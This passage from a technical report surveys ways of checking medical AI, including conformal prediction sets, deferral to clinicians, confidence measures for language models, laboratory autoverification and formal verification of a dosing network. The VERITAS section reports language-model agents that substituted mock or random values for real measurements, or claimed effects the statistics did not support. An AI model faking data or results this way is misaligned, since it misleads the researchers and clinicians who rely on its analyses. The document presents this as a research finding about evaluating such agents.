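The method guarantees that the set contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 90% if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, which together with the 99 calibration scores makes 100. Exchangeability makes this score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the cutoff if it is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%, or possibly higher if there are ties.

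The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although the sets will be larger. The 90% is an average over both patients and the calibration cases a hospital might have. With one group of 99 cases, the true rate can easily be a few percentage points higher or lower.

Prediction sets can become unreliable when new images differ from those used for calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a tissue classifier on slides from three clinics. Coverage, the share of sets containing the right answer, met the target on new slides from those clinics but not on slides from two others. Coverage also missed the target when they changed only the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the other two clinics restored coverage. A hospital that adopts the method therefore needs its own labelled cases, and needs new ones if its patients or equipment change.

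### What 90% coverage can hide

An overall rate can hide a much lower rate in a small group. Mehrtens and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black.

| | Patients | Sets with the right diagnosis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Black patients | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 905 | 90.5% |

The system meets its 90% target overall, but its set of possible diagnoses omits the right one for 19 of the 50 Black patients. In real skin-lesion data, the sets included the right diagnosis more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for every other diagnosis, including melanoma.

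Calibrating prediction bands separately for each group can make them more reliable, but it can also make them less reliable. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of brain and memory measurements related to Alzheimer's disease. They used conformal prediction to put a band around each forecast, meant to contain the later measurements 90% of the time. For people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, a band calibrated on everyone contained the later measurements at 87% of visits, while a band calibrated only on people with two copies did so at 56%.

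The small number of patients explains the drop. With n calibration cases, the largest score covers a new case with probability n/(n + 1), so four cases give at most 80%. A group needs at least nine cases to reach 90% and 19 to reach 95%. Some groups also have larger forecast errors than other patients, so a band calibrated on everyone is too narrow for them however much data it uses. The researchers pooled data and corrected for both problems, which raised coverage for people with two copies to 91%, with a band 1.6 times as wide as one calibrated on everyone.

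Other evidence is mixed. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found low coverage for several patient groups in the MIMIC-IV hospital data, and reports that existing remedies often produce much larger prediction sets. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) found fairly stable coverage across groups in two medical image datasets. The standard guarantee doesn't include this stability, so each hospital would have to check coverage for its own patient groups.

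Conformal prediction is also less useful when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a system outputs "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. It meets a 90% target, but the doctor learns nothing from the two-answer sets, and every single-answer set is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore warn against releasing single-answer sets as though they had a 90% guarantee. To release single answers, they recommend the kind of threshold used for abstention.

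### Learning which cases to refer

Referring a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician is more likely than the system to get it right. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, tries to learn when this is so. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but it doesn't use the image (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

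For each confidence score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are each right. It refers cases to the clinician in the range where the clinician does better, typically the middle of the scale, and accepts the AI's result near 0 and 1. Because few people in a screening programme have the disease, many ranges can fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates to choose a range that is more likely to work for new patients.

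Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested CoDoC, which uses an AI's confidence score to decide whether to accept its result or refer the case to a clinician. They used past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer. Compared with double reading, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% while detecting as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. The tests all used old records, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the cases that CoDoC referred. CoDoC would also accept a wrong result if the confidence score lay in a range where the AI is usually right.

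In later work, the system can give help when it refers a case. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help, and combined the radiologists' answers into one. The AI was right for 92.0% of labels, the radiologists for 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help for 92.3%. A program that chose between the AI and the unaided radiologists was no more accurate than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the program could also choose the radiologists with AI help, its accuracy rose to 97.5%, and it referred 38% of cases.

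The program did equally well when its only input was which of 14 findings was in question. It had probably learned which reader was better at each finding, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, rather than which patients were difficult. This is useful for dividing up work but doesn't show whether an individual result is reliable.

A system can also wait for more information before giving a diagnosis. *DoC* (2026) tested this on 60 transcribed emergency conversations and compared the system with one clinician. After 30% of the conversation, the system was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%. After the whole conversation, the system was right in 80.0% and the clinician in 90.0%. The clinician also reviewed the system's successive decisions and rated them as harmful in 20 of the 60 cases.

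### Confidence measures for language models

Asking a language model how confident it is takes less computing than other ways of estimating its confidence. Another way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but it accounts for how the other answers are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to allow for different wordings of the same idea. A program first groups the answers by meaning, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one. It then calculates H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing.

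Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times. If seven answers are A and three are B, the agreement is 70% and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If seven are A and each other option appears once, the agreement is still 70%, but the entropy is 1.36 bits. The program can simply group multiple-choice answers by option. Grouping free text is harder and adds another possible source of error.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared these measures on 94 multiple-choice cases with images, running each case 20 times on four models. They also tested a combined score that multiplies how often an answer appeared by its average stated confidence. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

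| | Stated confidence (first answer) | Agreement | Entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

No measure was best for every model. The combined score came first for three of the four, but the researchers devised it after seeing the same data, and with 94 cases most differences within a row could be due to chance. Repetition also takes time. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer once and 29 minutes to answer 20 times, though about ten runs seemed to be enough.

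Other studies also found repeated answers more informative than stated confidence. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, semantic entropy over ten answers performed best overall, while most methods that used a single answer were poor at both calibration and discrimination. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* found that models were more likely to be right when they chose the same option every time, but that their stated confidence did not reliably track accuracy.

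A model's confidence can change for reasons unrelated to the patient. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, adding worked examples with a specialist's reasoning to the prompt raised average confidence by 21%. A confidence threshold chosen for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. Confidence can also stay high when it should fall. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on 500 medical questions under increasing uncertainty, including missing clinical information. Accuracy fell, but confidence barely reflected the loss. When the right answer was unavailable, some models kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

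### Confident errors that repetition does not reveal

Agreement and entropy can detect an error only if the model's answer varies. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that made the same mistake on a question from a medical dataset. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version's answer changed, but the other gave the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, not errors that a model has learned from its training data.

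Repeated errors are common in some tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) had several people run the same difficult science questions. In 28% of the cases, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to everyone who ran them. A few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement may have come from a preference for certain answer letters.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model assigned at least 95% probability. Among these, agreement across ten answers was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. A measure based on how the model spread its remaining probability over other words reached 0.69 and 0.73. It would still often rank a confident error above a correct answer, and it needs probabilities that commercial models may not provide. Both models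 are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

The ultrasound study also found that wrong answers tended to recur. Gemini 3 Pro got 70 of the 94 cases right on its first attempt and 68 by majority vote over 20 attempts. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models repeated known, clinically serious mistakes when the same situation was presented in different ways. Consistency helped explain differences between models, but a single model's consistency on a medical concept did not predict where it would make mistakes. A hospital could use consistency to help choose a model, but this result gives it little reason to skip checking that model's most consistent answers.

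## Can rules and independent calculations catch a wrong result?

A fixed rule doesn't depend on how confident a system is, so it can catch a confident error that the system would repeat if asked again. Clinical laboratories have long used such rules to decide which results to release without human review, a practice called autoverification. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute published a guideline on it in 2006.

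### How a laboratory releases a result

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software applies all of them to each result:

1. **Quality control.** The laboratory regularly measures control samples. If their results break statistical limits, the software stops releasing patients' results for that test.
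2. **Instrument flags.** The analyser reports clots, mechanical faults and signs of a damaged or cloudy sample.
3. **Measuring range.** The value must not exceed what the analyser can measure.
4. **Critical values.** If a value is dangerous, staff notify the clinician and then verify the result themselves.
5. **Plausible range.** For most tests, this is the normal range widened by the measurement error that the laboratory tolerates.
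6. **Delta check.** The value must not differ too much from the patient's last one, if that is at most 90 days old.
7. **Consistency.** Related tests must fit together. For example, direct bilirubin is a part of total bilirubin and can't exceed it.

If a result breaks any rule, the software sends it to a specialist and names the rule.

The limit for the delta check comes from a formula:

largest allowed change = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

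CV_A is the percentage by which repeated measurements of one sample vary, and CV_W is the percentage by which a healthy person's level naturally varies. The √2 is there because both the old and the new result vary. For potassium, the limit is 14.4%. With a multiplier of 1.96, about one in 20 patients whose health hasn't changed will exceed the limit by chance.

### A damaged blood sample

Blood cells contain about 30 times as much potassium as the fluid around them. If cells burst while a nurse is drawing blood, potassium leaks out and raises the measured value. *Improved potassium reliability in whole blood through hemolysis detection* calls such damage the leading cause of rejected samples worldwide. Burst red cells also release haemoglobin, which colours the fluid, so an analyser can measure the damage. Each 0.1 g/dL of free haemoglobin adds 0.40 to 0.51 mmol/L of potassium, according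 to research that Wu cites in *The importance of hemolysis detection among neonates for interpretation of potassium results* (2024).

Suppose two patients each had a potassium of 4.2 mmol/L last month, and damage to today's samples raises each result by 0.9. The normal range is 3.5 to 5.0.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| True potassium | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Measured potassium | 5.2 | 4.1 |
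| Plausible range | Held | Passes |
| Delta check | 24% change, held | 2% change, passes |
| Consistency with other tests | Passes | Passes |
| Free haemoglobin | Held | Held |

Patient A's result breaks three rules, but Patient B is the one in danger, because low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Damage to the red cells has raised Patient B's value into the normal range and close to last month's, so only a direct measurement of haemoglobin catches the error. Until recently, bedside analysers that test whole blood could not make that measurement. Wu warns that even when a laboratory reports the damage, clinicians may overlook the note because the potassium value looks normal.

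The haemoglobin check sometimes misses an error too. *Pseudonormokalemia case report* (Šálek and Stejskal, 2024) describes a 50-year-old man with sepsis whose first sample showed a potassium of 4.0 and no free haemoglobin. A second sample, taken less than four hours later in a tube that prevents clotting, gave 2.9. The man had unusually many platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, and they had probably released potassium as the first sample clotted. The laboratory caught the error because it recommends a second kind of sample whenever the platelet count exceeds a limit. A programmer could easily add that rule to an automatic system, but only after someone had discovered the problem.

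### How many errors get through

The Turkish laboratory released 71% of results automatically but only 21% of tubes, because a single held result holds the whole tube. A normal range usually excludes 5% of healthy people, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside its normal range (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Çinpolat could not calculate how many errors the rules missed, because staff did not independently judge every result. Staff did find some during the trial period, when small changes in voltage or water conductivity slightly shifted sodium, potassium and chloride results and the software passed them. The laboratory then narrowed the plausible ranges for these tests. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, written for Croatian laboratories, advises testing every rule in this way before any result goes out automatically.

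Gao and colleagues gave 151 of 4,540 specimens released by the thyroid system in Beijing to two senior technologists to recheck, who found no errors. Finding none in 151 rules out only error rates above about 2%. At 2%, the system would have released about 860 specimens with errors in its first three months of routine use. The technologists judged whether the results made sense, so they too could have missed a wrong but plausible value. Two of the study's authors worked for Siemens, which supplied the analysers and the software.

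Blood from the wrong patient is especially hard to detect because the result can be accurate for the person whose blood was tested. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate at about one in 1,000 samples and describes that as an underestimate. If one patient's potassium is 4.2 and the other's is 4.5, the 7% difference is too small for the delta check to flag. A new patient has no earlier result to compare.

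Contamination can also produce a wrong result that looks plausible. Fluid from a drip may dilute a blood sample and make the patient look anaemic. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* used machine learning to find such samples in past records, along with the unnecessary blood transfusions that followed. A version that worked in real time would be harder to build because it couldn't use the patient's later results.

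### Machine learning in place of the rules

A machine-learning model can weigh many measurements together instead of testing each against its own limit. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) compared several models with the rules at a hospital in southern Thailand, using 63,201 blood counts. Of these, 31% needed review, usually because the analyser's count of the different white cells disagreed with a manual count. The best model, XGBoost, builds many decision trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The approximate numbers below are for the 12,641 counts kept for testing.

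| | Needed review but passed | Held unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 430 | 4,760 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 95% | 190 | 1,620 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 97.5% | 100 | 2,710 |

The model made fewer errors of both kinds, but the hospital's rules were a weak baseline. One rule holds for review any count in which red cells make up less than 36% of the blood. The average among results that needed no review was 37%, so this rule alone probably held a large share of them. Relaxing it might have reduced the model's advantage. The model also relied most on the analyser's own warnings, and neither the model nor the rules used a delta check. The model's sensitivities match the 95% and 97.5% targets so closely that the researchers probably chose the thresholds using the test cases, which would make its results look slightly better than they should.

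*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a model that passed 88% of reports and, in blinded testing, had a false-negative rate of 0.62%. The review recommends reporting wrong releases separately from unnecessary holds, because a wrongly released result can reach a patient, while an unnecessary hold takes up staff time.

Blood samples rarely come from the wrong patient, so alarms for this error are often false. In one study the review describes, mostly of children, an estimated 1% to 67% of alarms were correct, depending on the threshold.

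### Recalculating a dose and checking an outline

In radiotherapy, planning software uses a scan and the treatment machine's settings to calculate how much radiation each part of the body will receive. A second program with separate code can repeat the calculation from the same scan and settings. If the plan gives a tumour 2.00 grays per session and the second program calculates 1.88, the difference is 6%. A hospital that tolerates differences of up to 5% would investigate before treating the patient. Comparing the dose at many points can also reveal an error that affects only part of the treated area.

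This check can find a programming fault, a corrupted file or a poor approximation in one of the two programs, but not a mistake that both share. If the outline of the prostate is in the wrong place, both programs will calculate the dose to the wrong tissue, and their results will agree. The results will also agree if the hospital gave both programs the same faulty measurements of its machine.

The outlines therefore need a separate check. Software can compare an organ's volume with its volume in earlier patients, look for gaps or stray fragments, and test whether the outlines of two organs overlap. These rules are suited to catching gross errors, such as a bladder outline that stops halfway up the organ.

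A shifted outline is harder to catch. Suppose the target is a sphere 5 cm across and the software draws it perfectly but 1 cm too far to one side. The volume and shape are right, but the outline scores only 0.70 on the Dice scale of overlap, below the 0.78 that the two oncologists' hand-drawn prostate outlines scored against each other. A rule about the distance to neighbouring organs might catch this shift. To catch smaller shifts, the hospital would have to tighten the rule, which would then stop more correct outlines of patients with unusual anatomy. Even a simple rule requiring two kidneys would stop the correct outline of a patient who has had one removed.

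### Fixed rules around a language model

Rules can also limit what a language model can do. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients can speak or type to a conversational agent to report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* states that separate software computes the insulin instructions from parameters that a healthcare provider sets. The provider chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the method of adjustment.

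The decision summary does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company announced a product with patient-facing language models, but notes that this may not be the version the FDA cleared in December.

The FDA's clearance documents (2025) describe further limits. One adjustment can change a dose by at most 20% unless the provider sets a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the provider. The company may later add new ways of entering data, but the dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

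With this design, a language model can't make up a dose, but it could still pass a wrong number to the calculator. If a patient says "118" and the agent records "180", the software will calculate a dose for a blood sugar of 180. The 20% limit would keep a dose of 20 units from rising above 24 in one step, but repeated errors could raise it to almost 35 units in three steps, unless the provider's maximum stopped it first. The app also wouldn't lock in response to a symptom that the agent failed to record.

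The FDA summary gives no error rate for recording what patients say. The company tested the software and studied whether patients and providers could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. The FDA cleared the app as equivalent to an older insulin calculator, d-Nav, in which patients type their data on a keypad.

### Statistics from code that actually runs

A language model that analyses data can invent a result, just as it can invent a dose. Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026) built VERITAS to prevent this. The system tests medical hypotheses on collections of scans. Several language-model agents agree on a plan, another program outlines the organs or tumours, and an agent writes code that measures them and runs a statistical test. The agents then give a verdict.

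A fixed formula separately labels the evidence. The hypothesis is "supported" if the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect is in the predicted direction. If the p-value is higher, the label depends on statistical power, the chance that a study of that size would detect an effect large enough to matter. The hypothesis is "refuted" if power is at least 80%, and the study is "underpowered" if power is lower. The agents reach their verdict without seeing this label, so a reader can compare the two.

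The researchers ran 64 hypotheses about heart disease and brain tumours ten times each. With GPT-5.2 as the main model, the majority verdict was right for 81.4% of the hypotheses that the data could test. Verdicts that claimed an effect without a significant p-value were rare, at 0.4%, or 2.7% with smaller models. When GPT-5.2 worked alone and wrote a single script, the rate of such verdicts was 11 to 12%, even though the script ran on real data. It fell to zero when the model could read the output and revise its work.

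Stoffl and colleagues also found that some of the code used mock or random values in place of real measurements. This happened in 3.6% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 10.9% with the smaller models. A rule can catch this error, and automatic checks rejected many of these analyses.

The checks could not catch a poor choice of analysis. One hypothesis was that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have larger enhancing areas than tumours with the mutation. Enhancing areas are the parts that light up on a scan after an injection of contrast dye. The data strongly support the hypothesis (p ≈ 10⁻²⁸), but in four runs the agents adjusted for tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive a tumour is. The p-value rose to 0.593, and the agents concluded that there was no association.

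Adjusting for a third factor is useful when that factor distorts a comparison. Here, the researchers argue, grade is a mediator, a step through which the gene has its effect. Tumours without the mutation are mostly of the highest grade, and those tumours enhance the most. Comparing only tumours of the same grade therefore removes much of the difference the agents were supposed to measure. The details of the regression may also have mattered, since the benchmark lists a similar hypothesis as supported even though it adjusts for grade.

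All four runs passed the automatic checks because the code ran on real data and 0.593 is an ordinary p-value. A fifth run failed because its code listed two main predictors where the plan had only one. The checks compared the code with the plan, so they could find that mismatch but not the mistake in the plan. Stoffl and colleagues point out that an expert who read the saved plan could spot the adjustment and rerun the analysis without it.

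## What can be proved mathematically about a medical AI system?

Formal verification attempts to prove, before anyone uses a system, that it can never produce a certain kind of wrong result. Someone states a property in mathematical terms, such as "the dose never exceeds 1.5 units", and a program called a verifier then tries to prove it for every allowed input. By contrast, a fixed rule checks each result as it appears, testing covers only the inputs that someone tried, and conformal prediction guarantees only an average error rate across patients.

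To prove a property of a neural network, developers have to specify the allowed inputs, the trained network, and the outputs they want to forbid. A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If it finds one, the property is false, and the developers have an exact case to study. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

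### A small example

Suppose a tiny network takes one input, x, between 0 and 1, and calculates

dose = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

Each term is one ReLU neuron, which replaces a negative value with zero. The developers want to prove that the dose never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, finds the range of each term separately. Since x lies between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first term is at most 1. The second term is also at most 1, so the dose is at most 2. This bound neither proves nor disproves that the dose stays within the limit of 1.5. It is too high because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The first term reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is 0, so the dose never reaches 2.

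The verifier can get better bounds by splitting the input range at 0.5.

| Range of x | First term, at most | Second term, at most | Dose, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The dose stays within the limit in both halves, so the property holds for every x. The dose reaches its true maximum of 1 at x = 0 and x = 1. If the developers had chosen a limit of 0.9, x = 0 would be a counterexample, so no amount of splitting would have proved the property.

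A more precise method, CROWN, needs fewer splits because it bounds each term with a straight line that depends on x. Between 0 and 1, the first term is never greater than x, and the second is exactly 1 − x. The dose is therefore at most x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum, so no splitting is needed. In larger networks, the lines usually fit less well, and the verifier has to split again.

### Why proofs become costly

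Splitting at 0.5 settled whether the first neuron was off (with an output of zero) or on. A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 192 neurons. Verifiers can often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. The problem is NP-complete, so such a method would also solve many other hard problems quickly. A verifier that runs out of time gives no answer.

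Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB just to store its weights. A 64-by-64 image already has 4,096 pixels, and a chest X-ray is far larger. They tried two ways of dividing the work between two graphics processors. The first halved the peak memory on each processor but gave much looser bounds for deeper networks. The second reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% and gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

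### Vancomycert: an antibiotic dose with a proven limit

A network that calculates a drug dose can be much smaller than one that analyses scans. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built one with 192 neurons in two hidden layers to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network calculates the next dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

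The researchers trained the network entirely on synthetic data. They simulated 50 patients for 24 days, used a simple rule to choose each dose, and trained the network to imitate that rule. They did not evaluate how well its doses would treat an infection, since their aim was to show that a network could satisfy a safety property. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the training data, because the verifier checks the finished network.

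To link doses to concentrations, they used a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single container of volume V. After a patient swallows a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D × kₐ ÷ (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ measures how fast the body absorbs the drug, and kₑ measures how fast the body eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) ÷ (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The peak equals k × D, where D is the dose and k depends only on kₐ, kₑ and V, so doubling the dose doubles the peak. When a patient takes several doses, the model adds up the concentrations from each dose.

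The property that the network has to satisfy is that, for every current concentration c from zero up to the safety limit,

c + k × (dose chosen by the network) ≤ safety limit

This is simple enough for Marabou, a verifier that handles only linear statements about a network. The allowed inputs cover patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Each run fixes the values of kₐ, kₑ and V, so a patient with different values needs a new run.

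### From one dose to unlimited time

The property covers only one dose. Sirman and colleagues used Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that if the property holds, the concentration also stays within the safety limit after any number of doses. The proof requires the time between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak.

1. When the next dose is due, the concentration is 12 mg/L. By the property, the new dose can add at most 8 mg/L.
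2. All earlier doses have already peaked, so their combined contribution can only fall from 12 mg/L.
3. The total therefore stays at or below 20 mg/L until the following dose.
4. At that point, the concentration is again between 0 and 20 mg/L, so the same reasoning applies.

This is a proof by induction, so it holds for the thousandth dose as well as the second. Other verifiers track the network and the patient forward through time, and their approximation errors grow with each step.

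The formal theorem adds up only the doses the network has given, so it leaves out any vancomycin already in the blood when treatment starts. The same reasoning would cover this earlier vancomycin, provided its concentration was already falling.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two proofs fit together. Marabou proves that this network has the property, and Rocq proves that any dosing function with the property is safe. Earlier researchers had combined such proofs by hand, with no automatic check that both concerned the same property. The team's software, Vehicle, lets a developer write the property once and translates it for both programs. Vehicle can also use the property during training, so that the network learns to satisfy it. The team connected Vehicle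 to four proof-checking programs, including Rocq. The dosing proof in Rocq is about 1,200 lines long.

The Rocq theorem could be useful even without Marabou. Since it applies to any dosing function with the property, a developer could take a network too large to verify and cap each dose at (safety limit − c) ÷ k, and the capped system would satisfy the property. Such a cap resembles the fixed dose limits in the UpDoc insulin app, but with a proof that it is low enough. Verifying the network itself matters more when developers can't express safety as a simple cap.

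### What the dosing proof assumes

The proof applies to real patients only as far as they resemble the model. The model assumes that patients swallow vancomycin, but doctors give it through a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that models with several compartments are more accurate, but they chose the simpler one to make the proof manageable.

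Even if the model has the right form, its numbers may be wrong for a particular patient. Suppose the concentration is 12 mg/L and the model predicts that the next dose will add 7 mg/L, for a total of 19 mg/L. If the patient's true V is 20% smaller than assumed, the dose will add 8.75 mg/L, and the total may reach 20.75 mg/L, above the limit. k can also change during treatment. If the kidneys start to fail, the body eliminates the drug more slowly, and a k calculated on the first day will be too low.

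Sirman and colleagues describe the sum of the separate doses as an overestimate, which would leave some margin for such errors. But their model assumes that the body eliminates the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, which makes the sum exact.

The proof also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration. If a blood test gives 12 mg/L when the true value is 14, the network could output a dose that raises the concentration to 22 mg/L. Daggitt and colleagues do allow for measurement error in their other example, a self-driving car in a crosswind. They prove that the car will stay on the road if its sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units and the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit at a time.

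The property rules out overdoses but not ineffective treatment. A network that always gave a tiny dose would satisfy it but leave the infection untreated.

Finally, Rocq accepts Marabou's result without rechecking it, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the conclusion. The researchers also had to adjust the property because of Marabou's limitations. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must output a dose below a tiny threshold, and the proof counts that dose as zero, so a real device would have to round it down to zero as well.

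### No formula for "this scan shows cancer"

A dose limit is easy to write as a formula, but most of what doctors want from an image classifier is not. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that should recognise dogs and cats. To prove it correct, someone would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need a neural network. Nobody can write such a definition for "this scan shows cancer" either. Developers could instead require the right label on 10,000 particular scans, but they can check that by running the network on those scans.

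Some narrower properties do have precise definitions. The most widely studied is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the label the model gives it. A verifier might prove, for example, that a scan keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1%. An attempt to prove robustness might have exposed the weakness in the kidney-ultrasound model that failed when the file format changed, because saving an image in another format usually changes its pixels only slightly.

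A robust network can still give wrong labels. One that labels every scan as healthy, for example, is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only changes within the chosen range, and a slight movement by the patient can change many pixels by more than 1%.

Bollig also describes a fairness property, which requires the same decision for two people who differ only in sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity. A medical system could satisfy this property and still be less accurate for one group, for example if doctors had underdiagnosed that group in the training data. Another property is that two networks give the same label for every input in a given set. A hospital could then replace a large network with a smaller one and get the same results for those inputs, including any errors the large network made.

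### Proving the software around the AI

Much medical software contains no neural network and has requirements that engineers can state exactly. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue for formally verifying the software in artificial organs. An artificial heart's software must warn of any fault it finds, let a second controller take over when the main computer breaks down, and never stop the pump while one power supply still works. Engineers can test these behaviours only in situations they think of, while the device may run for months inside a patient. A proof would cover every situation the specification allows, and a failed proof can give the exact sequence of events that causes a fault.

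Other industries have used such proofs for decades. On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, engineers proved the logic of the driverless trains instead of testing each unit of code, and the developers report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Before NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis found five timing faults in its control software, but faults of the same kind later interrupted its operations in flight.

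A formal proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, and it depends on assumptions about the hardware and on how well any model matches the code. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they also write that formal verification leaves "nothing to chance", which is too strong. They recommend using it alongside existing quality checks and monitoring the assumptions once the device is in use. Several of them work for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, and their paper doesn't compare failure rates for medical devices developed with and without proofs.

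Cost has been a major obstacle, but it is falling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that has historically taken experts years. The proofs show that particular parts of the libraries won't crash on inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong dose. To rule that out, someone must still specify how the program should behave before an AI system can verify it, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*.

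## Can one AI system check another?

Formal proof cannot verify that a summary is faithful, because nobody can define faithfulness mathematically, but a second AI system can compare the summary with the patient's record. Developers have tried having a language model grade a whole text, check each claim separately, or test a diagnosis against a list of requirements for that disease. A hospital can also run several systems on the same case and treat disagreement as a warning.

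### Grading a whole text

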